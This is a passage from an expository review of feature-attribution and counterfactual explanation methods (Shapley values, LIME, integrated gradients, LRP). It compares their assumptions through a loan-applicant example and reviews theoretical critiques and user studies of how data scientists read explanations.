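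Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can help to detect a proxy, which is a feature that stands in for another one, though Kumar and colleagues report that some researchers consider such credit paradoxical. Suppose a lender's model leaves out ethnicity but includes postcode, which is correlated with it. The interventional credit for ethnicity must be zero, which could wrongly reassure an auditor, but the conditional credit will usually not be zero. Chen and colleagues suggest this use but note that there are simpler ways to find proxies, such as checking the correlations directly.

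A non-zero conditional credit is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. In the example above, *z* gets a credit of 1.2 only because it is correlated with *x*, and *x* might be a good basis for the prediction. The auditor also needs data on the excluded feature and a suitable explainer. According to Kumar and colleagues, the conditional version of TreeSHAP, a fast explainer for models built from decision trees, cannot give credit to a feature outside the model, because the trees contain no information about it.

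#### Inputs unlike the training data

The interventional version can test the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but an interventional explainer that treats the third as missing will try values from other cases, such as −1. Less extreme mismatches are common. For example, the explainer might combine one applicant's debt of zero with another's monthly repayments of £400.

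The model's output for such an impossible input still affects the Shapley values, as with the blanked-out words in the beer reviews. This does little harm with a linear model, which applies the same rule to every input, but a deep network can behave on impossible inputs in ways unrelated to how it behaves on real ones.

Watson cites Janzing and colleagues, who defend the interventional version by arguing that ordinary learning algorithms do not model how features depend on one another, so it is proper to set each feature independently of the others. This argument is convincing if the aim is to describe the model as a mathematical function, but less convincing for an applicant, who wants to know how the model treats people who could exist.

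The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but someone has to estimate how the missing features vary for every possible set of available ones. With 20 features, there are more than a million such sets. Researchers therefore use simplifications, such as assuming a normal distribution or training a second model to fill the gaps, and any resulting mistakes become part of the explanation. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22".

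Interventional values describe how a model's output responds when someone replaces its inputs. Conditional values describe how much an observer learns about the output from each feature's value. Watson says each "is the right answer to a different question", and Chen and colleagues argue, from one experiment on loans and another on genes, that the choice depends on the application.

Users may not know which version they have, because the explainer's name is not enough to identify it. Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined their Shapley explanations with the conditional version, but that KernelSHAP estimates them as if the features were independent, which in effect gives the interventional version.

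### Path, neighbourhood and conservation rule

Explainers that do not compute Shapley values involve other choices. The result of integrated gradients depends on its path from the reference to the input. For *f = x₁x₂*, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½. A path that raises *x₁* to 1 before it changes *x₂* gives all the credit to *x₂*, because the output stays at 0 until *x₂* begins to rise. The curved path *x₂ = x₁²* gives ⅓ to *x₁* and ⅔ to *x₂*. The total is 1 each time. Sarpong and Commey show that the end points fix the total and the path determines how the features share it.

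Researchers also use other paths. Guided integrated gradients adapts its path to the model, so it can give interchangeable features different attributions. Blur integrated gradients starts with a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it.

LIME's result depends on which altered inputs count as near the original. Suppose a lender's model estimates a risk of 30% for anyone who earns less than £25,000 and 10% for everyone else, and an applicant earns £24,000. If the altered incomes are all within £500 of hers, the estimate never changes and LIME gives income no weight. If they are spread evenly up to £5,000 either side, the line LIME fits falls by about 2.9 percentage points for every extra £1,000. Which result is more useful depends on whether she could plausibly earn £1,000 more, which can't be determined from the model.

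Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a neural network, dividing the output among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the features. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer, but there are several ways to divide it. Suppose a unit's output of 2 is the sum of +3 from one input and −1 from another. Dividing the output in proportion to these contributions gives the inputs 3 and −1. Another common rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. If it doubles them, the proportions become 6 to −1, and the inputs get 2.4 and −0.4. Both results add up to 2, but the negative contribution looks much less important in the second.

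Methods can also differ in the total they divide. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the whole output, while DeepLIFT, a related method, divides the output's difference from a reference. For the refused applicant, layer-wise relevance propagation would divide 30 points and DeepLIFT would divide 20.

### Which output, and which features?

An explanation also depends on what counts as the output. The loan attribution explained the estimate of 30%, but the applicant may care more about the refusal. To explain the refusal, we can set the output to 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, keeping the typical applicant as the reference. The output is then 1 whenever missed payments and debt both take her values, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are ½ for missed payments, ½ for debt, and 0 for income and years in her job. Income added 3 points in the original attribution, so she could correctly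 be told either that her income raised her risk score or that it made no difference to the decision.

Someone must also decide what counts as one feature. An image explainer can treat each pixel separately or group them into regions, and a text explainer can work with words or parts of words. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions at different levels are not directly comparable.

Adding an exact copy of a feature can change the explanation, as Kumar and colleagues prove for conditional Shapley values. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, *A* and *B*, which both have a mean of 0 and both equal 1 for the person being assessed. Each feature gets ½ of the credit. If an exact copy of *B* is added to the list, as when a lender records the same income in pounds and in euros, the model and its prediction stay the same, but the credit for *A* rises to ⅔, and *B* and its copy get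 ⅙ each. The credit shifts because the output changes only once *A* and at least one version of *B* are available, and *A* is now more likely to be the one that completes the pair.

Kumar and colleagues add that the problem could affect an audit for discrimination. If a sensitive feature is perfectly correlated with a harmless one, two auditors could get different figures for the same model because only one of them listed both features.

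### Which model?

So far the model has stayed the same, but a lender often has several models of similar accuracy to choose from, and they may reach the same decision in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied how much the explanations of such models differ. It used 24 datasets and five kinds of model: four built from decision trees, and logistic regression, which is linear. It included only cases where all five predicted the same class, such as "high risk". For each pair of models, it compared how Shapley values ranked the features, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

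In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed. For 200 people in a census dataset, the top predictors of income were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, a tree-based model, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. Someone who audited only the logistic regression might suspect a sex bias that would not appear in the explanation for XGBoost.

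Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to what each kind of model can represent. If an outcome depends on education and experience in combination, a tree-based model can learn the combination. A linear model can only add a separate amount for each feature, so it divides the credit among education, experience and whatever is correlated with them.

This mechanism is plausible, but the figures probably overstate its effect. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. These explainers can use different value functions, so some of the gap may come from the explainers rather than the models. In a smaller check on five datasets that used LIME for every model, the gap between the average correlations fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximations, but a drop would also be expected if the choice of explainer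 had contributed to the gap.

A second experiment, on 20 datasets, kept the training data the same. XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation below 0.5 in 61.9% of cases. Two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that randomness in training has no effect. However, XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models may have been identical.

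The models were also not strictly equivalent, because they predicted the same class but could give different scores, and their average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the study covers only tables of data with two possible outcomes, and that neural networks do not fit the account well. Pairs of neural networks fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, compared with 10.0% for pairs of tree-based models.

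Even if the true gap is smaller, a user who chooses the type of explanation cannot control this part of the answer. The lender determined it by choosing a model, probably for its accuracy or cost.

### Are attributions causal effects?

The applicant's attribution gives debt 8 points, which is how much debt contributed to the model's calculation. This doesn't show that paying off the debt would make her less likely to default, just as a model that links asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia doesn't show that asthma protects people. Predicting the effect of paying off the debt would require a causal account of why people default.

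Sarpong and Commey list several misreadings that they say have appeared in published research. One is that a feature with a larger attribution matters more to the underlying phenomenon. Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Both conclusions require strong further assumptions.

The second can be wrong even as a statement about the model. Kumar and colleagues give the example *f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²*, where *x* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 gets the maximum score of 2, and the Shapley value of *x* is +2. Raising *x* to 2 would lower her score to 1, but she might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher *x* would raise it.

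The term "interventional" may encourage this mistake, because it sounds like a claim about what would happen if someone took action. But the intervention is only on the model's inputs, and changing one leaves the others as they were. Watson distinguishes such model-level explanations from system-level ones, which must account for how changing one feature affects others in the world.

### What does a counterfactual take for granted?

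A counterfactual explanation also rests on assumptions, though it may seem more useful as advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan examined these assumptions in a 2020 paper, and the loan example shows why they matter. Suppose each contribution is proportional to the difference from the typical applicant, so that £1,000 of debt, £1,000 of income and one year in the job are each worth one percentage point. The applicant needs to get from 30% to 25%, which she could do with £5,000 less debt, £5,000 more income, five more years in her job, or one missed payment instead of two.

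All four are true of the model, but she cannot act on all of them. She cannot undo a missed payment, only wait until it is more than a year old, and she would have to wait five years to gain five more years in her job. Kumar and colleagues mention work by Ustun and colleagues that restricts the search to features a person can change.

Most methods recommend the counterfactual closest to the original input, which assumes that a smaller change is an easier one. Watson considers distance an unsatisfying measure of difficulty. Reducing debt by £5,000 and earning £5,000 more are equal changes in pounds, but one may be far harder for the applicant than the other. Distance also leaves out actions that aren't in the list of features, such as finding a guarantor. Watson also doubts that a counterfactual should be preferred for being marginally closer, given measurement errors and the limits of the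 training data.

A counterfactual that changes one feature also assumes that the others stay the same. Suppose the applicant takes a new job that pays £5,000 more. Her higher income lowers the estimate by 5 points, but her years in the job drop from six to zero, which raises it by 6. Her new estimate is 31%, and the lender refuses her again although she did what the explanation described.

Finally, the lender may be using a different model by the time she reapplies. As Thackshanaramana notes, two models that classify a person identically can require different changes from her, so a counterfactual that was correct for the old model may not be enough for the new one.

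## Does the best type of explanation depend on its use?

Users would not need to choose a type of explanation if one type were right for every purpose. Two groups of researchers have each argued that a single type is right, but they disagree about which.

### The argument from axioms

The argument for Shapley values rests on a uniqueness theorem by Lundberg and Lee. They concluded from it that any other method of giving features additive scores must violate local accuracy, consistency or both, and they proposed Shapley values as a unified measure of feature importance.

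Consistency is the most persuasive of the theorem's three requirements. Suppose the lender revises its model so that debt adds more to the estimate than before, whatever other features are available. If the explanation's figure for debt then went down, applicants would have good reason to feel misled.

Local accuracy is easier to reject. It makes sense for someone who wants to break down a gap of 20 percentage points, but someone who asks which facts were enough for the refusal doesn't need contributions that add up to a total. The theorem also takes the value function as given, and the rival argument is mainly against that function.

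### The argument from logic

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) starts from a logical definition of explanation. A set of features explains a prediction if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and no smaller subset does. This is stricter than the minimal sufficient subset in the loan example, where the prediction only had to hold when the other features took their baseline values.

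The stricter test can give a much longer answer. The applicant's missed payments and debt do not guarantee her refusal, because the lender would accept someone who matched her on both but had a high enough income. If £1,000 of income is worth one percentage point, as before, she would get an estimate of 24% with an income of £30,000, and twelve years in her job instead of six would have the same effect. The only set of features that guarantees the refusal therefore contains all four.

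Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset in this strict sense, and irrelevant otherwise. They object to Shapley values because an irrelevant feature can get more credit than a relevant one.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features, each either 0 or 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

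| *x₁* | *x₂* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When *x₁* is 1, the output is 1 whatever *x₂* is. The only minimal sufficient subset is therefore {*x₁*}, and *x₂* is irrelevant.

To compute the Shapley values, Létoffé and colleagues average the output over the possible values of any missing feature, treating them as equally likely. The average is 0.75 with neither feature, 1 with *x₁* alone, 1.25 with *x₂* alone, and 1 with both. So *x₁* adds 0.25 if it is added first and subtracts 0.25 if it is added second, which gives it a Shapley value of 0. *x₂* adds 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, which gives it a Shapley value of 0.25. *x₂* therefore gets all the credit, even though *x₁* guarantees this prediction whatever the value of *x₂*.

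The example works only if any change in the output counts as a different prediction. Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs as the same if they differ by no more than 0.5, so 1.5 is the same as 1 under their rule. Setting *x₂* to 1 would then also guarantee the prediction, which would make *x₂* relevant. But *x₁* would still be relevant and have a Shapley value of zero, so half of the objection would remain.

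The size of the numbers does not matter either. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) write the table's outputs as 1 − 6*α*, 1 + 2*α*, 1 and 1. The Shapley values are then 0 for *x₁* and *α* for *x₂*, so increasing *α* can give the irrelevant feature, *x₂*, as much credit as one likes.

### How common is the problem?

*Explainability is NOT a Game* has a larger example, a decision tree with four yes/no features, A, B, C and D. The tree returns 1 if A is off and exactly one of the others is on, and 0 otherwise. When all four are off, it returns 0. Turning on A alone doesn't change this result, but turning on any one of B, C or D alone changes it to 1. As long as B, C and D stay off, the result is 0 regardless of A, so B, C and D are relevant and A is not. Yet A has the largest Shapley value, 0.1719, compared with −0.1198 for each of the others.

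A plays no part in either producing or changing the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore reject the argument that readers can use the signs to interpret the values, taking A's positive value to mean that it pushed towards 1, the result that did not occur. They also find cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

They then examined every function of four yes/no features except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.72% of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 possible inputs, and the problem occurred in only 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature ranked first, as in the tree above, for at least one input in 1.9% of the functions, and in only 0.16% of the combinations.

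The count gives equal weight to every possible function, including many that no one would get by training a model on real data, so it is a poor guide to how often a lender's explanations would be wrong. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had earlier shown that such cases exist, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that they exist for any number of yes/no features. The second paper leaves it to future research to identify which functions have the problem.

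### Two meanings of "influence"

Both arguments are valid, but they start from different assumptions. Anyone who wants numbers with Lundberg and Lee's three properties, and accepts their value function, has to accept Shapley values. Those values can still rank features wrongly if a feature matters only when it helps to guarantee the prediction.

The disagreement is clearest over the claim that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" will get a contribution of zero. Marques-Silva and Huang quote this claim from an earlier paper on Shapley values and take their examples as proof that it is false. But the mathematical requirement behind the claim concerns features that never change the value function, whichever other features are known. Feature A does change it, because learning that A is off, when nothing else is known, doubles the chance that the tree returns 1, from 3/16 to 3/8.

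Whether an explanation should give A credit depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who wants to know what fixed the result at 0 can ignore A, but one who hopes to get a 1 by turning on B needs to know about A, because turning on B works only while A is off. Marques-Silva and Huang describe A as "absolutely unimportant for the prediction", which is true for the first reader but would mislead the second.

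### A repair that keeps Shapley values

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". In later papers with Létoffé, they blamed the value function instead and proposed a new one, in which *v(S)* is 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, *x₁* then gets 1 and *x₂* gets 0. In the decision tree, B, C and D get ⅓ each and A gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, with this value function, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

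The repaired numbers are still Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's theorem picks out the Shapley formula once someone has chosen a value function, so it supports the repaired and original values equally and can't determine which ones a user should see.

The repair also loses information, because the new values are never negative and so can't show that a feature counted against the prediction. Since only the full set of four features guarantees the loan applicant's refusal, each feature would get a value of ¼. Her six years in the job lowered her estimate but would get the same credit as her missed payments, so the values would be a poor answer if she asked what counted against her.

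The repaired values can also be harder to compute. For some families of models, computing the original values exactly is fast, but computing the repaired ones is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Létoffé and colleagues therefore tried a faster value function, which uses the share of possible inputs that keep the same prediction. They applied it to all 112 possible inputs of six small decision trees. The standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they took the trees from earlier work on the problem, and they acknowledge that the faster version comes with no guarantee. Marques-Silva and colleagues have since proposed a way to estimate the stricter version.

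### Loans and genes

Other researchers explicitly argue that the choice of explanation depends on its purpose. In the best-known case, Chen and colleagues compared interventional and conditional Shapley values in experiments on two tasks.

For the first task, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then reset up to ten of them to the average in that order, one at a time. After each step they recorded the model's log odds of default, a measure of risk that logistic regression computes by adding a separate amount for each feature. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional Shapley values.

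This result was close to inevitable. In a model that only adds, the interventional value of feature *i* is

*φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i)*,

where *β_i* is the model's weight for the feature, *x_i* is the applicant's value and *μ_i* is the average. That is exactly how much the log odds fall when someone resets the feature to its average. In the same way, the 8 points for debt in the loan example are what the applicant would save if she owed £6,000. The conditional values give some of the credit to correlated features, and resetting a feature that the model barely uses achieves little. The experiment thus confirms that interventional values describe the model's arithmetic, which the formula already shows.

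The experiment provides less evidence about real applicants, because no people took part and nobody checked whether applicants could have made the changes. Applicants cannot control some of the features, such as age. Chen and colleagues also left out counterfactual explanations, which seem the most natural choice for someone who wants to know how to get a loan.

The second task was to learn something about the world. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those genes and adding random noise, so they knew the right answer in advance. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group, and ranked the genes by their average Shapley value across many patients. The conditional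 values recovered more of the 40 genes at every point in the ranking, although both versions did better than chance.

If a Lasso keeps the wrong gene from a correlated group, the interventional values give no credit to the right one. The conditional values share the credit among the correlated genes, so the right gene at least appears in the list. However, they also give credit to genes with no effect on the response if those genes are correlated with ones that have an effect. Researchers who plan to test the genes in a laboratory can accept some false leads, but an applicant who acts on a false lead may waste a year paying off the wrong debt.

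Even for the genes, a scientist might do better to change the model than the type of explanation. Chen and colleagues also trained an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Interventional values for this model did about as well as conditional values for the Lasso. Training it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A loan applicant can't change the model, because she needs an explanation of the one the lender used to reject her.

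The two experiments support the claim that the purpose matters, but only within narrow limits. They compared two versions of one type of explanation, on linear models. The tasks also used different kinds of ground truth, since the loan task scored the explanations against the model and the gene task scored them against the process that generated the data.

### No explainer is best for every set of altered inputs

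*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a more general reason why no explainer can be best for everything. It shows that eight popular explainers, including LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and the plain gradient, all fit a simple linear model *g* to the complicated model *f*, so that the two agree as closely as possible on altered inputs around the original. The explainers differ in which altered inputs they use (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure disagreement.

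Let *d* be the largest error that the best possible simple model makes anywhere. Their theorem shows that however well an explanation fits the chosen neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*.

In the simple case of the lender with a single income cut-off, the model estimates a risk of 30% below £25,000 and 10% otherwise. The best straight line through the whole range is flat at 20% and is wrong by 10 points everywhere, so *d* is 10 points. For an applicant who earns £24,000, a flat line at 30% is a perfect explanation of how the model treats incomes within £500 of hers. The same line is wrong by 20 points for anyone who earns more than £25,000.

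The theorem does not limit explanations of a model that is itself simple, because *d* is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The four-feature loan model is simple in this sense, since it only adds up the contributions of its features. For other models, Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying the neighbourhood.

They also tested this on data about life expectancy and home-equity loans. They used each explainer to identify the least important features, altered those features, and measured how much the prediction changed. With a good explainer, the prediction should change little. When the test replaced features with zero, the best explainers were those that switch features off or scale them towards zero, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. When the test added small random amounts instead, the plain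 gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby inputs, did best.

So whoever designs the test can largely determine which explainer scores best. This happened in the loan experiment, where resetting features to the average favoured the explainer that compares them with the average. It may also have happened in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tests on tabular data.

Han and colleagues do offer some advice that holds across neighbourhoods. They say that if the model is linear, a good explainer should return the model's own weights. For continuous features such as income, this favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad over KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, which return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

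But this advice favours one question over another. In the loan model, the weight for debt is one point for every £1,000, so the applicant's risk would fall by one point for each £1,000 she paid off. Multiplying that weight by her £14,000 of debt gives 14 points, which is how much her debt adds to her risk compared with having none. Both figures are correct, and she might want either.

The theorem also covers only explainers that fit a simple model to a complicated one. Finding a minimal sufficient subset doesn't involve fitting a simple model, so the theorem neither supports nor undermines that type of explanation.

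### When attributions do no better than guessing

An applicant who reads that her income added 3 points to her risk will probably infer that earning a little more would lower it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when such inferences are safe for attribution methods with two particular properties.

- **Completeness:** the numbers add up, as local accuracy requires.
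- **Linearity:** if the model only adds up a separate amount for each feature, then each feature gets the number it would get if it were the only one.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both. An example of the problem involves two lenders whose models each add a separate amount for income to the amounts for other features.

| Yearly income | Risk added by model A | Risk added by model B |
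|---|---|---|
| £24,000 | 3 points | 3 points |
| £25,000 | 2 points | 5 points |
| £26,000 | 1 point | 2 points |
| £27,000 (baseline) | 0 points | 0 points |

For an applicant earning £24,000, a complete and linear method attributes 3 points to income under both model A and model B, because the attribution depends only on the top and bottom rows. But if she earned £1,000 more, her risk would go down under model A and up under model B. She can't tell from the attribution which model the lender is using.

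Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in general. For any attribution, and any way a model might behave close to the input, there is a model that has both. They apply this to a person who uses attributions to decide whether the output goes up or down when a feature increases. If her rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model whose output goes up, then it is right at most 20% of the time for some models whose output goes down. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "up" at random 80% of the time would do equally well.

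The theorem holds under two conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range the person is asking about, which it usually does. The model must also come from a class that includes functions made of several straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

This result covers the worst case, so attributions could still work well on most models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase or after a decrease, and whether it changed much at all. They then tried to predict both from the attributions. Predictions from Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing.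 On simple tables, methods that use only nearby inputs, such as the plain gradient and LIME, could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, though the test may have been too hard because it treated single pixels as features.

Interventional Shapley values were an excellent guide to lowering the predicted risk in the loan experiment, but there Chen and colleagues used a linear model and reset features all the way to the average, which is the comparison that the Shapley value measures. Bilodeau and colleagues used neural networks and made smaller changes. The success with LendingClub data is therefore no reason to expect the same from a neural network, or for an applicant who can change her income only slightly.

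As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first and then running the model many times on the relevant inputs to answer it directly. If the applicant wants to know whether an extra £1,000 would help, the lender can enter £25,000 and look at the result. This counterfactual test can't be wrong about how the model responds to that one change with the other features held fixed. But it answers only the question asked, and the applicant depends on the lender to run it.

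### Would another type avoid the problem?

A more recent result suggests that switching to another type of explanation doesn't solve the problem. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing, or more precisely, if it reduces the complexity of the set of plausible functions. If all one knows about the model is that it is a decision tree, Shapley explanations and anchors are uninformative in this sense. (Anchors are if-then rules about a set of features that should be enough for the prediction.) Gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if all one knows is that the model is a smooth function.

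These results matter most to auditors, who want to draw conclusions about the whole model from explanations of individual cases. The paper lists auditing and regulation among the uses its results affect, but it also derives conditions under which the explainers become informative.

An applicant, by contrast, wants to know about her own case. If the lender tells her that it would have accepted her with £5,000 less debt, she learns what she wanted to know, as long as the lender keeps the same model and nothing else about her changes. She still learns almost nothing about how the model treats other people. An accurate explanation can therefore be sufficient for one purpose and useless for another.

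### What people want from an explanation

The formal results concern what an explanation can tell someone about a model. They leave open which properties people care about. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that the answer varies with the task, and they compiled a list of criteria from earlier research. Besides faithfulness, the criteria include

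- **completeness:** the explanation covers everything the system uses, or helps people to understand many of its outputs (a different meaning from the one used by Bilodeau and colleagues);
- **compactness:** it gives only the necessary information;
- **stability:** it stays the same for similar cases;
- **actionability:** it helps people to decide what to do next;
- **translucence:** it is open about its own limitations.

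Some of these properties conflict. A Shapley explanation that gives a number to each of 40 features is more complete than a minimal sufficient subset of three, but much less compact. Liao and colleagues suggest that an engineer looking for faults might insist on faithfulness, whereas a layperson using a system for advice might accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. They cite a study in which people deciding under time pressure were less interested in explanations of how the whole model worked.

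Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. If a model treats two similar applicants very differently, faithful explanations of the two decisions must differ. Liao and colleagues note that some researchers value stability when the aim is to learn about patterns in the world and not just about the model. The loan task and the gene task differed in the same way.

To find out how priorities vary, Liao and colleagues asked crowd workers and specialists in explainable AI to consider the criteria in scenarios with different uses. They report that the two groups saw the criteria somewhat differently, which is a reason for developers not to rely on their own preferences when they choose an explainer for the public. However, the survey asked for opinions about criteria, not about types of explanation, and people can be wrong about what would help them. Finding out whether a preferred explanation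 improves decisions requires measuring those decisions.

Liao and colleagues also draw on work by Suresh and others that separates what people know from what they are trying to achieve. People in any role may want to check a model for bias, for instance, and the same applicant may have different aims at different times. It would therefore be a mistake to assign one type of explanation to applicants and another to auditors, and better to choose based on the question each person is asking.

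### From questions to types

The evidence supports using different types of explanation for different questions, though it is much stronger for some questions than for others. "Why this result?" has two rows in the table below because it can mean either how much each feature added to the result or which features were enough to produce it. The arguments from axioms are based on the first meaning, and the arguments from logic on the second.

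The question about a forbidden proxy arises when the lender has left the forbidden feature, such as ethnicity, out of the model. Conditional Shapley values can then give an auditor reason to suspect a proxy, but they can't confirm it. If ethnicity were an input, the auditor could change it and see whether the prediction changes.

No row has evidence from people who used the explanation to answer the question. "Tested" means researchers tried that type of explanation, or an alternative to it, on models.

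| Question | Defensible type | Tested or only argued? |
|---|---|---|
| Why this result: how much did each feature add? | Interventional Shapley values, with the baseline stated | Only argued, from axioms |
| Why this result: which features were enough? | Minimal sufficient subset, with a statement of what the other features may be | Only argued, from logic |
| What would change it? | Counterfactual explanation, checked by running the model on the changed input | Partly tested: Bilodeau and colleagues found two common attribution methods close to guessing on neural networks |
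| Is the model using a forbidden proxy? | Conditional Shapley values that include the forbidden feature, followed by other checks | Only argued: Chen and colleagues showed that an unused feature can get credit, but not that auditors find proxies this way |
| What holds in the world? | Conditional Shapley values, or interventional values for a model that spreads its weights over correlated features | Tested by Chen and colleagues in one simulation, with linear models |

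## What goes wrong when users do not know the assumptions?

Matching a type of explanation to a question helps only if the reader knows what the explanation means. Most of the evidence on whether readers understand explanations comes from studies of data scientists. They should understand them more easily than a loan applicant would, because they install the explainers and can read the documentation.

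### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They then planted similar problems in census data from 1994 and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to the average, 38, because missing values are often filled in with the average.

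Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model using either the SHAP software, which computes Shapley values, or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can inspect the curves. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Only three of the eleven noticed that the data recorded education twice, in words and as a number, which splits the credit between the two copies. Yet the participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

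Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, who all had access to a tutorial on their tool. One question was about what the feature scores represented in the chart for a single prediction.

| Description of the scores | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% |
| Repeated the title of the axis | 23.4% |
| Wrong | 54.6% |

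People who got it wrong often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. These errors are more basic than not knowing the baseline or the value function, and the survey did not ask about either of those. The percentages cover both tools, so they are not evidence against Shapley values in particular. SHAP users did read the charts less accurately than GAM users, but the two groups were looking at different models.

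About half of the participants saw manipulated charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds were willing to deploy it. No real deployment depended on their answers, and people might be more careful if one did.

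Participants who read the charts more accurately rated the model as less ready, as did those with more experience. This fits the idea that ignorance leads people to trust a model too much, but it is only a correlation. Careful people may both read charts better and hesitate more.

A later experiment makes the role of ignorance less clear. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same census data. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. Practitioners given one of four explanation tools answered only 41% to 44% correctly and took three to five minutes, while those without ready-made explanations answered 59% correctly and took about 20 minutes.

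The people without tools could still get explanations, but they had to write code or open hints, and the extra work may have made them think harder. Users of the two interactive tools opened about as many hints and still did badly, so hints alone do not account for the gap. In an exploratory analysis, participants with a more accurate idea of what their tool could do were no less likely to settle for a plausible wrong answer. Kaur and colleagues conclude that people stop looking once an answer seems good enough. If so, some of these mistakes come from haste, and knowing the assumptions would not prevent them.

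Not every study found overconfidence. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 46 participants used either LIME or SHAP. About three-quarters said the explanations did not give them enough information to deal with a new case. SHAP users who felt confident tended to answer correctly.

### When explainers disagree

A user who runs several explainers on one prediction may get different answers. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows four explanations of a neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. The plain gradient ranks a measure of family history as the most important feature, whereas SHAP ranks glucose first. Body mass index counts against diabetes according to SHAP, but in favour of it according to LIME and integrated gradients.

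Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explainer for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. All but one knew that the numbers from different explainers are not directly comparable, but most still expected the explainers to agree on which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. This data scientist saw a clear contradiction, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

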